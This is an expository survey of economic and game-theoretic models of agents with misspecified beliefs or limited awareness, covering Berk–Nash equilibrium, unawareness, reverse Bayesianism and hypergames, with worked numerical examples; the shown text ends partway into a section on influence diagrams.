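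This is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which agents may be wrong only about things they never observe. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed it independently in 1993. The firm forgoes 48 in every period, compared with 1.3 for the firm whose model ruled out the truth, so having the truth among the candidate models does not guarantee better decisions. But this firm's error is easier to correct, because a single period at the low price would reveal it. A firm that gave some probability to the truth and cared enough about future revenue would try the low price.

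Some misspecified models do no harm. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive income tax without realising that the rate rises with income. If she earns x thousand dollars, she pays x²/400 thousand in tax, and the effort is as bad for her as losing the same amount again. She should earn $100,000, because at that income the tax takes half of the last dollar and the effort of earning it offsets the other half.

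If she believes that the tax is a fixed share of income, she estimates that share from her average rate. She ends up earning $133,000, believing that she pays a third of every dollar when she actually pays two-thirds of the last one. She works a third more than she should and is worse off by the equivalent of about $5,600. If she instead fits a straight line, with a fixed charge as well as a rate, its slope matches the true rate on her last dollar because her income varies a little from year to year. That rate is the only quantity that affects her choice, so she earns exactly $100,000 even though her model of the tax schedule is still wrong.

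In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, Zhu and Han (2026) find a similar result for networked agents whose costs depend on what their neighbours do. Agents who mistake their neighbours' combined influence for a fixed feature of the environment still arrive at the Nash equilibrium, because they estimate its size correctly. Agents who track only some of their neighbours generally do not. A modeller who only wants to predict choices could use the true model for the worker with the straight line or the agents with the fixed estimate. But the modeller has to represent the agents' wrong model to find out that the true model predicts the same choices.

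### Pooling cases and misreading causes

In 2005, Philippe Jehiel proposed a more structured kind of error, in which agents sort situations into categories and learn only how other people behave on average in each category. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the resulting solution, *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium for agents who believe that other people's behaviour within a category doesn't depend on the details of the situation.

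They illustrate this with a buyer and a better-informed seller. Suppose a used car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that is at least the car's value to him. A bid of $4,000 attracts only cars worth up to $4,000 to their owners. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to the buyer. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the buyer should not bid.

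Now suppose the buyer puts all cars in one category. She has excellent records of what owners accept and what cars are worth, but she does not connect the two. The average car is worth $7,500 to her, and she expects to get that average value whatever she bids. A higher bid gets her more cars but less profit on each, and she calculates that her best bid is $3,750. The cars she buys at that price are worth about $2,800 to her. If she divides cars into two categories, those worth more than $7,500 to her and those worth less, she bids $1,875. Finer categories bring her closer to the right answer.

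The error also depends on what the buyer observes. If she sees the value only of cars she has bought, she will lower her estimate of the average car from $7,500 to about $2,800 and cut her bid to about $1,400. The cars she buys at that price will be worse still, so her bid will keep falling towards zero, which is the right decision, though she won't understand why. A buyer with complete records will keep losing money.

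Ran Spiegler's agents have the wrong causal story. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, he represents an agent's story by a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent measures each link correctly and multiplies the results:

p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π p(xᵢ | x_R(i)).

Here p is the true long-run distribution of the variables, and x_R(i) denotes the variables that the agent's graph R shows as direct causes of xᵢ. If the graph omits or reverses an arrow, p_R can differ from p even though each of its factors is accurate. Among distributions consistent with the graph, p_R has the lowest relative entropy, so this agent too fits a misspecified model as well as possible.

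Suppose that a root disease strikes a grower's crop in half of all seasons. It reduces the value of the harvest from 10 to 0 and causes spots on the leaves. A spray that the grower can apply at the start of the season costs 4 and prevents the spots, but does nothing for the roots. The grower believes that the spray prevents spots and that spots ruin the harvest. (Spiegler's own example is a dieter who thinks a chemical in the blood causes ill health, when it is really a symptom.)

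If the grower sprays in a share q of seasons, clean leaves occur in every healthy season and in diseased seasons with spraying. A fraction 1/(1 + q) of seasons with clean leaves therefore have a good harvest, while seasons with spots never do. Spraying guarantees clean leaves, which otherwise occur only half the time, so the grower believes that spraying raises the value of the harvest by

10 × [1/(1 + q) − ½ × 1/(1 + q)] = 5/(1 + q).

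A grower who never sprayed would estimate the gain from spraying at 5 and start, while one who always sprayed would estimate it at 2.5 and stop. The apparent gain equals the cost of 4 when q = 1/4, so in equilibrium the grower sprays in one season out of four, even though spraying brings no benefit.

### Which errors last

People sometimes change their models, but these theories, taken literally, imply that every misspecification lasts forever, because Bayes' rule never gives positive probability to something the agent has ruled out. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data. A few agents adopt a wider set of candidate models, and models that lead to acts with higher payoffs spread.

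The monopolist's model fails this test. Suppose many such firms share the model, one in 36 of them charges 10, and a few start to consider values of a up to 40.3. For those few, the values that best fit all the firms' records are a = 40.3 and b = 3.43, which imply a revenue of 66.9 at a price of 2 and 59.7 at a price of 10. They therefore always charge 2 and earn 68, while the others earn 66.7 on average, so the wider model spreads.

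A self-confirming equilibrium survives any such change. The firm that always charges 10 already predicts its sales perfectly, so no new candidate can fit them better. Other equilibria survive because a better fit does not always lead to a better decision. A new candidate may improve the predictions for the acts people already take but worsen those for an act they are considering. Agents who drop one false assumption and keep the rest may overreact and do worse than before. Even newcomers who do no better can upset an equilibrium if their unusual acts produce data that lead everybody else to change. Fudenberg and Lanzani also suggest that errors last longer in closed groups of similar people, who act alike and so produce less varied evidence.

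In games, a wrong model can even be an advantage. Suppose that two firms with no costs each choose an output, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that one firm ignores its rival, believes that the price is α minus half its own output, and estimates α from experience. The other firm has the correct model and knows what the mistaken firm believes. In equilibrium, the mistaken firm produces 6, its rival cuts back to 3, and the price is 3. The mistaken firm therefore estimates α as 3 + 6/2 = 6, so an output of 6 maximises its expected revenue. It earns 18, and its rival earns 9.

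*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that errors like this can spread in a population where everyone else has the correct model. In some settings, a wrong model can spread this way only if it leaves something to estimate. The mistaken firm would do equally well in a larger market because its estimate of α would rise, whereas a firm with a fixed belief that α = 6 would still produce 6. The error benefits nobody once everyone makes it, since two mistaken firms would each produce 4.8 and earn only 11.5. He and Libgober also find models that do badly when rare but well when common, because agents who mostly meet people like themselves see different data and draw different conclusions.

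All these agents act as if their best candidate were true. A more careful agent might suspect that every candidate is wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, gives players this kind of caution. One simple criterion of the type he builds on values act a at

min over p of { EU_p(a) + c·D(p, p̂) },

where p̂ is the probability distribution from the agent's model, D(p, p̂) is the relative entropy of p̂ if p is true, and c is smaller the less the agent trusts the model. The agent asks how badly the act could turn out if the model were somewhat wrong, and gives less weight to larger errors. In the grower's original problem, c = 10 gives waiting a value of 5.8 instead of 7. A grower who distrusted the forecast this much would harvest, which is worth 6.

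Formenti proves that when players reason from a wrong model, more informative feedback may rule out some combinations of acts that could otherwise persist, but never allows new ones. Greater caution has no predictable effect on which combinations can persist, because a player who doubts the model may avoid the act that would have exposed its mistakes.

### An experiment with a medical test

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether people correct a wrong model when the evidence is plentiful and does not depend on their choices. The task was equivalent to judging a medical test. A disease affects 15 per cent of people, and the test gives the right result 80 per cent of the time for sick and healthy people alike. The probability that someone with a positive result is sick is

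(0.15 × 0.8)/(0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41.

Many people answer 80 per cent, which ignores how rare the disease is. More than half the participants started with beliefs of this kind. They then played 200 rounds, learned the truth after each one, and could see a record of all past results. Another group did the same without being told the 15 and 80 per cent figures, so they could learn only from results. Further groups had extra help.

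| What participants received | Average belief after 200 rounds (correct answer: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Both figures | 54% |
| Neither figure | 46% |
| Both figures, and a message that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both figures, and a running summary of results | 44% |
| Neither figure, and a running summary of results | 41% |

Participants who had both figures started at 64 per cent on average and improved slowly, but ended up further from the truth than people who had less information. The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded participants who had ignored the rarity of the disease in the first round.

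In another version, participants could lock in their answer at any time and stop looking at results. Of the participants given the figures, half chose to see more than 20 rounds and 4 per cent saw all 200. Of those not given the figures, 94 per cent saw more than 20 rounds and 31 per cent saw them all. Esponda and colleagues estimate that overconfidence in the first answer and inattention to the results contributed about equally to the gap. In a voting problem, people also learned less when they had the relevant figures. When the researchers made the description of the options more complicated, participants were less confident and the difference disappeared.

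This experiment is good evidence that a wrong model can persist despite a great deal of contrary data, but it does not fit the strict definition of misspecification. If the participants had ruled out the truth, being told that their first answer was wrong could not have brought them so close to it. They seem to have been able to consider the right answer but to have seen no reason to look for it. A modeller who assumes that people can never abandon a wrong model may therefore overstate how long the error will last. The experiment also did not test the feedback loop in the monopolist's case, because the participants' answers did not affect what they saw.

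### What the modeller has to specify

To predict what an agent with a misspecified model will do, the modeller needs the true situation, the candidate models the agent considers, and a rule for how true outcomes shape the agent's beliefs. The rule has to include what the agent observes, because the agent's beliefs depend on it, as the used-car buyer's did.

Esponda and Pouzo explain the drawback of simply measuring the agent's final belief and putting it into the model. They use a story from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about instructors who thought that criticism worked and praise backfired. Students who do unusually badly tend to do better next time, and those who do unusually well tend to do worse, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism caused the improvement and praise caused the decline.

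Suppose that each performance is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An instructor who praises every above-average performance and criticises every other one will conclude that criticism raises the next performance by 0.80 and praise lowers it by 0.80. Suppose a second instructor acts on such beliefs but loses 2|s| in reputation for criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one, where s is the performance. In the Berk–Nash equilibrium, this instructor criticises everybody who scores below 0.88, which is 81 per cent of students. The apparent effects are now +0.33 for criticism and −1.43 for praise. Both instructors have the same misunderstanding, but a modeller who measured the first instructor's beliefs and attributed them to the second would get both figures wrong.

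Deriving beliefs this way also answers part of the complaint that a modeller who abandons rational expectations can explain anything. Once the modeller has chosen the candidates, the data determine the beliefs. But the modeller is still free to choose the candidates, and Li and Oikonomou show that even a slight misspecification in an employee's beliefs can greatly reduce what an employer earns from the best possible contract. A modeller therefore needs evidence about which possibilities people consider, and people's choices alone may not provide it. If the monopolist charges 10 in some period, an observer can't tell from that price alone whether its model rules out the truth or it has never tried a lower price.

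## Agents who have not thought of a possibility

An agent's candidate models can leave out the truth because it has not occurred to her. Economists call this *unawareness*. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants.

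Being unaware of the regulations differs from giving them a probability of zero. A man who gives them zero probability includes them in his model but has ruled them out, so he would sell a neighbour insurance against them for a penny, and mentioning them to him changes nothing. The unaware man has no opinion about them, and a single question is enough to make him think of them. The two may also act differently before anybody asks. For example, the small print of the contract might promise $100 if the city permits the driveway. The man who is sure the city will permit it counts on the $100. The unaware man skims past the clause, as he would one that promised $100 if the city forbade the driveway.

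Sellers may disclose less when customers have never thought of a possibility than when they are merely uncertain about it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao in which two competing sellers know about a possible side effect that their customers have never thought of. In ordinary models of disclosure, customers treat silence as bad news, so sellers reveal what they know. Customers who have never thought of side effects infer nothing from silence, so both sellers may keep quiet if mentioning them would shrink the market.

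### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set S of states. An event E is a set of states, and ¬E is the set of all the others. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened. Dekel and colleagues add U(E), the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and ask that it meet three conditions for every event:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that he does not know it.
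- KU introspection: KU(E) = ∅. The agent never knows that he is unaware of E. He may know that he is missing something, but not that it is E.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Standard models also assume *necessitation*, K(S) = S, which means that the agent knows anything that is true in every state. Together these leave no room for unawareness:

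U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of them. Plausibility then implies that he does not know that he does not know of his unawareness. But by KU introspection, it is true in every state that he does not know of his unawareness. By necessitation, he knows whatever is true in every state, so he does know that he does not know of it, which is a contradiction. He must therefore be aware of the regulations.

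Giving up necessitation does not help much. If we assume only that the agent knows the consequences of what he knows, the same steps imply that an agent who is unaware of even one possibility knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try a weaker assumption, that an agent who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it happens, it happens". Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one possibility is unaware of every possibility.

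Before 1998, many economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting an agent process information badly. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. If a man breaks in (state a), the dog barks, and if a strange dog gets in (state b), the cat howls. In both cases Watson realises what has happened. If nobody comes (state c), there is silence, but Watson misses its significance and still thinks that all three states are possible. In state c he does not know that a man has broken in, and he does not know that he does not know it, since he would know that only in state b. He therefore seems unaware of the human intruder. But he is unaware of the intruder exactly in state c, and in the model he is aware of state c. He is thus aware of exactly which possibility he has overlooked, which makes no sense.

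Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using each state as both the analyst's and the agent's description of a way the world might be. If the agent has not thought of the regulations, his descriptions should not mention them, but the analyst's must.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, disputes the result. He argues that an agent who is unaware of something already violates necessitation, so assuming necessitation cannot count against the standard model, and he proposes a revised version that permits unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that a single set of states may be inadequate for only one of them. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what "unaware" means. Its three conditions seem right for the man who has never thought of the regulations.

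### Sets of states with smaller vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced the single set of states with several, some richer than others. Schipper illustrates their approach with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce their value by $20, but has not thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

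The richest set has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. Two smaller sets have two states each, which describe only the lawsuit in one set and only the innovation in the other. The poorest set has a single state that describes neither. Whatever the true state, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit set possible, and believes that the buyer is thinking in terms of the single state that describes neither event. Similarly, the buyer considers only the two states in the innovation set possible, and believes that the owner is thinking in terms of that same single state.

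This blocks one step of the proof. The sentence "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in every state that mentions the innovation, but neither true nor false in the states the owner has in mind. He can therefore know everything that is true in all the states he has in mind without knowing that the sentence is true.

Suppose that the lawsuit and the innovation each have an even chance of happening, independently. The owner values a share at $90 on average and the buyer at $110, so both are glad to trade at $100. Each can explain the other's willingness by assuming that the other thinks a share is worth exactly $100. Across the modeller's four states, a share is worth $100 on average, so neither side gains on average from the trade. If both considered all four states and had the same information, neither would expect to profit.

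An older approach, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, uses a single set of states and attaches to each state a list of what each agent is aware of. An agent consciously knows whatever follows from the agent's information and is also on the agent's list. Schipper objects that this approach credits people with knowledge they cannot use, as if Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The modeller also could not show such a model to the buyer, because she would learn about the lawsuit by reading it.

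### Games with awareness

When several people interact, what one has overlooked affects what the others should do. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study this with a two-move game. Player A can go across or down, and going down ends the game. If A goes across, player B chooses between across and down.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A down | 1 | 1 |
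| A across, B down | 2 | 3 |
| A across, B across | 0 | 2 |

If both players know all this, A should go across, because B will then prefer down and A will get 2. Suppose instead that A does not know that B can go down. A then expects 0 from going across, so A goes down and gets 1. B's option to go down would have helped both players, and B loses 2 because A has not thought of it.

Halpern and Rêgo describe such a situation by a triple (𝒢, Γᵐ, F). Γᵐ is the modeller's game, which contains every move and records what each player is aware of at each point. 𝒢 is a collection of games that includes Γᵐ and every game that some player might think is being played. The map F takes a game and a point where a player has to move, and gives the game that player thinks is being played and the points in it where the player might be. In the example, let Γ¹ be the game without B's downward move. At the start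 of Γᵐ, where A moves, F gives Γ¹. After A goes across, B moves and F gives Γᵐ, since B knows the whole game. In Γ¹, both players think Γ¹ is being played, because A cannot imagine B thinking of a move that A has not thought of.

The map is also needed when both players are aware of every move. Suppose A knows about B's downward move but thinks that, with probability p, B has overlooked it. Going across is then worth 2(1 − p) to A, so A goes across if p is below 1/2 and down if it is above. At p = 0.6, A goes down and both players get 1, although neither has overlooked a move.

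A strategy in an ordinary game is a plan for every situation that could arise, but nobody can plan for a move they have not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player i a separate strategy σᵢ,Γ′ for each game Γ′ that i might come to believe in. A *generalised Nash equilibrium* is a collection σ* of these strategies such that, for every i, every such Γ′ and every alternative strategy σ,

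EUᵢ,Γ′(σ*) ≥ EUᵢ,Γ′(σ*₋₍ᵢ,Γ′₎, σ),

where EUᵢ,Γ′ is i's expected utility in Γ′, and σ*₋₍ᵢ,Γ′₎ stands for all the other strategies in the collection. Each version of a player does as well as possible in the game which that version believes in.

### Can an ordinary game do the same work?

Halpern and Rêgo prove that a collection of strategies is a generalised Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of a larger, ordinary game. In this larger game, each version of a player is a separate player. Chance first selects one of the games in 𝒢, giving each a positive probability, and the players then play it. The version of player i who believes the game is Γ′ receives i's payoff if chance selected Γ′, and 0 otherwise. The result holds whatever the probabilities, and it implies that every game with awareness has a generalised Nash equilibrium.

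For the two-move example, the ordinary game has three players: A, the B who knows about the downward move, and the B whom A imagines. A cannot tell whether chance has selected Γᵐ or Γ¹, but receives a payoff only in Γ¹. In Γ¹, A gets 1 by going down and 0 by going across, so A goes down.

The theorem makes the explicit representation largely unnecessary for computing equilibria. But the modeller must work out all the games in 𝒢 and the map between them before writing down the ordinary game. The ordinary game also misrepresents A as someone who knows that B may be able to go down but does not care what happens in that case. None of its three players receives A's payoff from the game that A is really playing. To find out that A has forgone a payoff of 2, or what would change if somebody told A about the missing move, the modeller has to go back to Γᵐ and F.

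The match is also less exact for stricter solutions. In the two-move game with full awareness, there is a second Nash equilibrium in which A goes down because B's strategy is to go across, although B would not want to do so if the time came. *Sequential equilibrium* excludes such empty threats by requiring sensible choices even at points that the players never reach. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, extended it to games with awareness, but found that the extended version corresponds to a new concept in the ordinary game. The usual sequential equilibrium assumes that a player considers possible every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one, which is not true of an unaware player. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states formally that the points at which a player has the same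 state of mind can outnumber those she considers possible.

Schipper has a more basic objection to looking for equilibria here. Economists often justify equilibrium by supposing that players have learned what to expect of each other by playing the game many times. But players cannot have learned how others respond to a move they themselves had never thought of, so when somebody makes such a move, it is unclear how they would form new shared expectations. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead assume only that players try to make sense of a surprising move by asking what a reasonable opponent could have meant by it. Rêgo and Halpern's results partly answer the objection, because they imply that generalised equilibrium assumes less shared knowledge than its name suggests. They show that, in games where everyone moves at once and nobody is unaware of anything, generalised equilibrium is closely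 related to *rationalizability*, which requires a strategy to be a best response to some reasonable belief about the others but does not require that belief to be correct.

### Suspecting that something is missing

People often know that they may have overlooked something. This is consistent with KU introspection, as long as they cannot say what they have overlooked. Halpern and Rêgo represent such suspicions with *virtual moves*. A player who suspects that an opponent has an option she has not thought of adds an unnamed move to her own model of the game, along with her best guess at what would follow.

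In the two-move game, suppose that A has not thought of B's downward move but believes, with probability q, that B has some further option. A guesses that B would take this option and that A would get 1.5 from it on average. Going across is then worth 1.5q to A, so A goes across if q is more than 2/3. A vague suspicion can therefore lead A to the right choice, even though the move is really worth 2 to A. It could also lead A to the wrong choice, since a virtual move need not correspond to anything in the modeller's game. Halpern and Rêgo's existence theorem still holds when players have such suspicions.

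They suggest that a country may be more willing to make peace if it suspects that its enemy has an unknown weapon. They also apply the idea to chess programs, which estimate the value of the position where they stop searching, much as A guesses the value of an unnamed move. The same formal model can therefore represent an agent for whom computation takes time or effort and an agent who knows there are possibilities it has not thought of.

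Karni and Vierø (2016) use a single decision maker's choices to derive both a probability of discovering some consequence that the person cannot yet describe and a utility for it. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent experiments to learn what causes what, and accepts that her picture may be incomplete. Unknown outcomes appeal to her only when she expects little from the outcomes she knows about, so if she is doing well, she may never look for what she has missed.

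### How beliefs change when a possibility comes to mind

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to drop possibilities, but not how to add them. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite case. Suppose the man building a house thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the builders will finish in spring and a 0.4 chance that they will finish in summer. He then realises that the city might stop the work altogether, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The rule is that the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion:

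p̂(s) = (1 − δ)·p(s),

where p(s) is the old probability of state s, p̂(s) the new one and δ the probability of what has just come to mind. Spring falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and summer to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, and if the man later learned that the city would not interfere, Bayes' rule would take him back to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø define a state as an assignment of a consequence to each act, so two acts and two consequences give four conceivable states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two, and the rule then applies to the total probability of each pair.

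People can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence when they already knew of both. Karni and Vierø mention French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew of the bowls and the disease but had not considered that one could lead to the other. After such a discovery, states that had zero probability get a positive one.

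The rule does not say how large δ should be, or how to divide it among several new states. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, settle the division, but not the size of δ, by assuming that the results of different acts are independent. Suppose the doctors thought a medicine had a 0.6 chance of working, and now think there is a 0.1 chance that the bowls spread fever. The two states in which the bowls are harmless get 0.54 if the medicine works and 0.36 if it does not, and the two in which they are harmful get 0.06 and 0.04. The assumption would be wrong if both results depended on something else, such as how common the disease was.

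Philosophers have questioned whether the ratios should stay the same. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson imagine somebody who sees their partner enter a close friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. This person assigns a probability of 0.75 to an affair and 0.25 to an innocent friendship. Then someone points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems much less likely relative to friendship, but the rule appears to keep the odds at 3 to 1.

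In Anna Mahtani's example, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower. The guest thinks that only the landlord and his tenant, Bob, live there, and gives each an even chance of being the singer. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore have the same probability. The guest then realises that there might be a second tenant. If the guest gives a probability of 0.2 to the second tenant being the singer, the rule gives 0.4 to the landlord and 0.4 to Bob. But the probability that a tenant is singing is now 0.6, so the odds of landlord to tenant have changed from 1:1 to 2:3. No revision that gives the second tenant a positive probability can preserve both the odds of landlord to Bob and the odds of landlord to tenant.

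A defender of the rule can say that it holds in both cases if the old "friendship" meant friendship without a party and the old "tenant" meant Bob. If the party takes a probability of 0.6, the rule gives 0.30 to the affair and 0.10 to friendship without a party. Those odds are still 3 to 1, although friendship of either kind now has a probability of 0.70. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the modeller's list of acts and consequences determines what carries over. But the person in the story had not thought of a party, and so had no reason to think of friendship as "friendship without a party". Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is compelling under Karni and Vierø's assumptions but is not a general requirement of rationality, because growing awareness makes the distinction between old and new beliefs less clear.

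Another defence of reverse Bayesianism is that people usually learn facts when they become aware of something new. If the man hears about the regulations from a neighbour who also complains of slow builders, he should think a spring finish less likely relative to a summer one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two changes, first extending the old beliefs in proportion and then applying Bayes' rule to the new facts, so a changed ratio need not mean that the agent has violated reverse Bayesianism. This makes reverse Bayesianism harder to refute, because a critic has to show that the agent learned nothing else. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models growing awareness in a way that departs from reverse Bayesianism, and notes that disclosure can change people's beliefs in subtle ways, since it may both inform them and make them aware of more.

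There is little experimental evidence on reverse Bayesianism. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Becker and others whose results were consistent with it. They also report a criticism by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi that the theory makes no definite prediction about which available act people will choose when they discover a new consequence. An experimenter can instead ask participants for probabilities before and after a surprise, but participants who expect surprises may already have set some probability aside for them.

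## Putting several agents' views into one model

Suppose two growers, Ann and Ben, are deciding where to sell on Saturday. Ann can go to the town market or sell from her farm, and Ben can go to the town or a village. Ann's calendar lists a fair in the town that day. The council has cancelled it, but only Ben has seen the notice. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

| | Ben in the town | Ben in the village |
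|---|---|---|
| No fair, Ann in the town | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| No fair, Ann at her farm | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Fair, Ann in the town | 4, 5 | 6, 3 |
| Fair, Ann at her farm | 3, 8 | 3, 3 |

If there is no fair, Ann does better at her farm whatever Ben does, and in the only Nash equilibrium she is at her farm and Ben is in the town. If there is a fair, both do better in the town whatever the other does. Ann therefore goes to the town, expecting a payoff of 4.

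Ben's choice depends on whether he knows about Ann's mistake. If he does not, he goes to the town expecting to have it to himself, and gets 2 instead of 4. If he does, he goes to the village and gets 3. To predict what Ben will do, a modeller has to record what he believes about Ann's beliefs as well as what he believes about the fair.

### Turning a disagreement into a chance event

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, pointed out that a player's choice depends on what she expects the other player's payoffs to be, on what she thinks the other player expects hers to be, and so on. He proposed replacing this infinite sequence of expectations with a single lottery held before the game.

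In one of his examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. In his version, chance first draws each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm finds out about the other. A firm sees its own costs and whatever it has found out, which together make up its *type*. Both firms know the probability of every combination of types. Each firm now knows the rules and, like a poker player, just hasn't seen part of an earlier chance move, so the modeller can look for a Nash equilibrium in the usual way.

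To apply this to Ann and Ben, suppose that the council cancels one fair in ten, that Ben always sees the notice and Ann never does, and that both know all this. If Ann goes to the town, she gets 4 when the fair is on. When it is off, Ben realises that she will be there and goes to the village, so she gets 2. Her average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, more than the 3 she would get at her farm, so she goes to the town even when the council has cancelled the fair.

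These are the right choices if Ben knows that Ann has not seen the notice. But this version of Ann has made no mistake. She knew the fair might be off and was unlucky, whereas the Ann with the calendar is certain that it is on.

The lottery cannot represent that certainty if all the players' beliefs come from one set of probabilities, or *common prior*, which each player updates on private information. Suppose the common prior gave some probability to the actual situation, in which the fair is off and Ann is sure it is on. Ann would then have to give it some probability too, since nothing she has seen rules it out. She gives it none, so the common prior must also give it none, and Ben could not have reached his own correct belief from that prior. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, use this argument in a similar case. They also cite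 a textbook's observation that, among all the combinations of beliefs players could have, those with a common prior make up a set of measure zero. (That does not show that such combinations are rare in practice, because people often learn from the same sources.)

Harsanyi assumed a common prior in most of his theory, but he also extended it to players without one. Another option is to keep the common prior and change the payoffs. If the prior gives the fair an even chance of being on, but Ann's payoffs are all zero when it is off, she will act exactly as if she were sure it was on. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that a modeller can do this for any finite game. However, Gal and Pfeffer (2008) point out in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* that the new game has fundamentally different beliefs and payoffs from the original.

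### A separate game for each player

*Hypergames*, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, represent Ann's mistake directly. A simple hypergame lists, for each player, the game that player believes everybody is playing. Ann's game is the lower half of the table and Ben's is the upper half.

*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) considers two solutions. In a *hyper Nash equilibrium*, each player chooses an act that is part of some Nash equilibrium of that player's own game, so Ann and Ben both go to the town. In a *best response equilibrium*, each player's act is the best reply to what the other actually does, according to the player's own payoffs. Ann still goes to the town, but Ben goes to the village. This would look foolish to Ann, who thinks he is giving up 5 at the fair for 3 in the village.

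Hyper Nash equilibrium may allow several outcomes. In Sasaki and Kijima's example, one player thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the other thinks it is chicken, where each player wants to stand firm if the other will yield, but prefers yielding to both standing firm. The first player defects. The second may yield or stand firm, because chicken has one equilibrium in which that player yields and another in which the opponent does. Under best response equilibrium, the second player yields.

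In a simple hypergame, which *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) calls a first-level hypergame, each player believes that everyone else sees the same game. One mistake about the fair therefore leads Ann to think wrongly that Ben expects a fair, and Ben to think wrongly that Ann doesn't expect one. This model does not explain how Ben could know that Ann will be in the town. In a second-level hypergame, players also have beliefs about how their opponents see the game, so Ben can work out that Ann will go to the town and can choose the village himself.

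Sasaki and Kijima prove that a modeller can rewrite any simple hypergame as a *Bayesian game*, Harsanyi's game with types, provided the players need not share a prior. Ann and Ben each have two types, one that believes in the fair and one that does not. Each type is certain that the other player shares its belief. The hyper Nash equilibria correspond to equilibria in which every type does the best it can given its own beliefs. The best response equilibria correspond to those in which the types use the actual probabilities of the type combinations. In this example, an Ann who believes in the fair always meets a Ben who does not.

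The rewritten game therefore gives the same predictions under either solution, but it may describe the players less well. If Ann had never thought of the village, her game would not include it. To rewrite the hypergame as a Bayesian game, the modeller would have to add the village to her game and give Ben a very low payoff for going there. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) reports that Sasaki and Kijima saw this treatment of unawareness as a reason to keep the hypergame. They also noted that some hypergame solutions, such as stability under misperception, have no counterpart in the Bayesian version. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) adds that hypergames can be easier to solve, because the modeller examines only a few perceived games, whereas a Bayesian game requires a best response for every belief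 a player might reach about the other's type.

### Predicting a decision from a diagram

An *influence diagram* is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows into a chance event or a payoff show what affects it, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. In Ben's diagram, an arrow runs from the notice to his decision, and others run from the fair and from both growers' decisions to his payoff.

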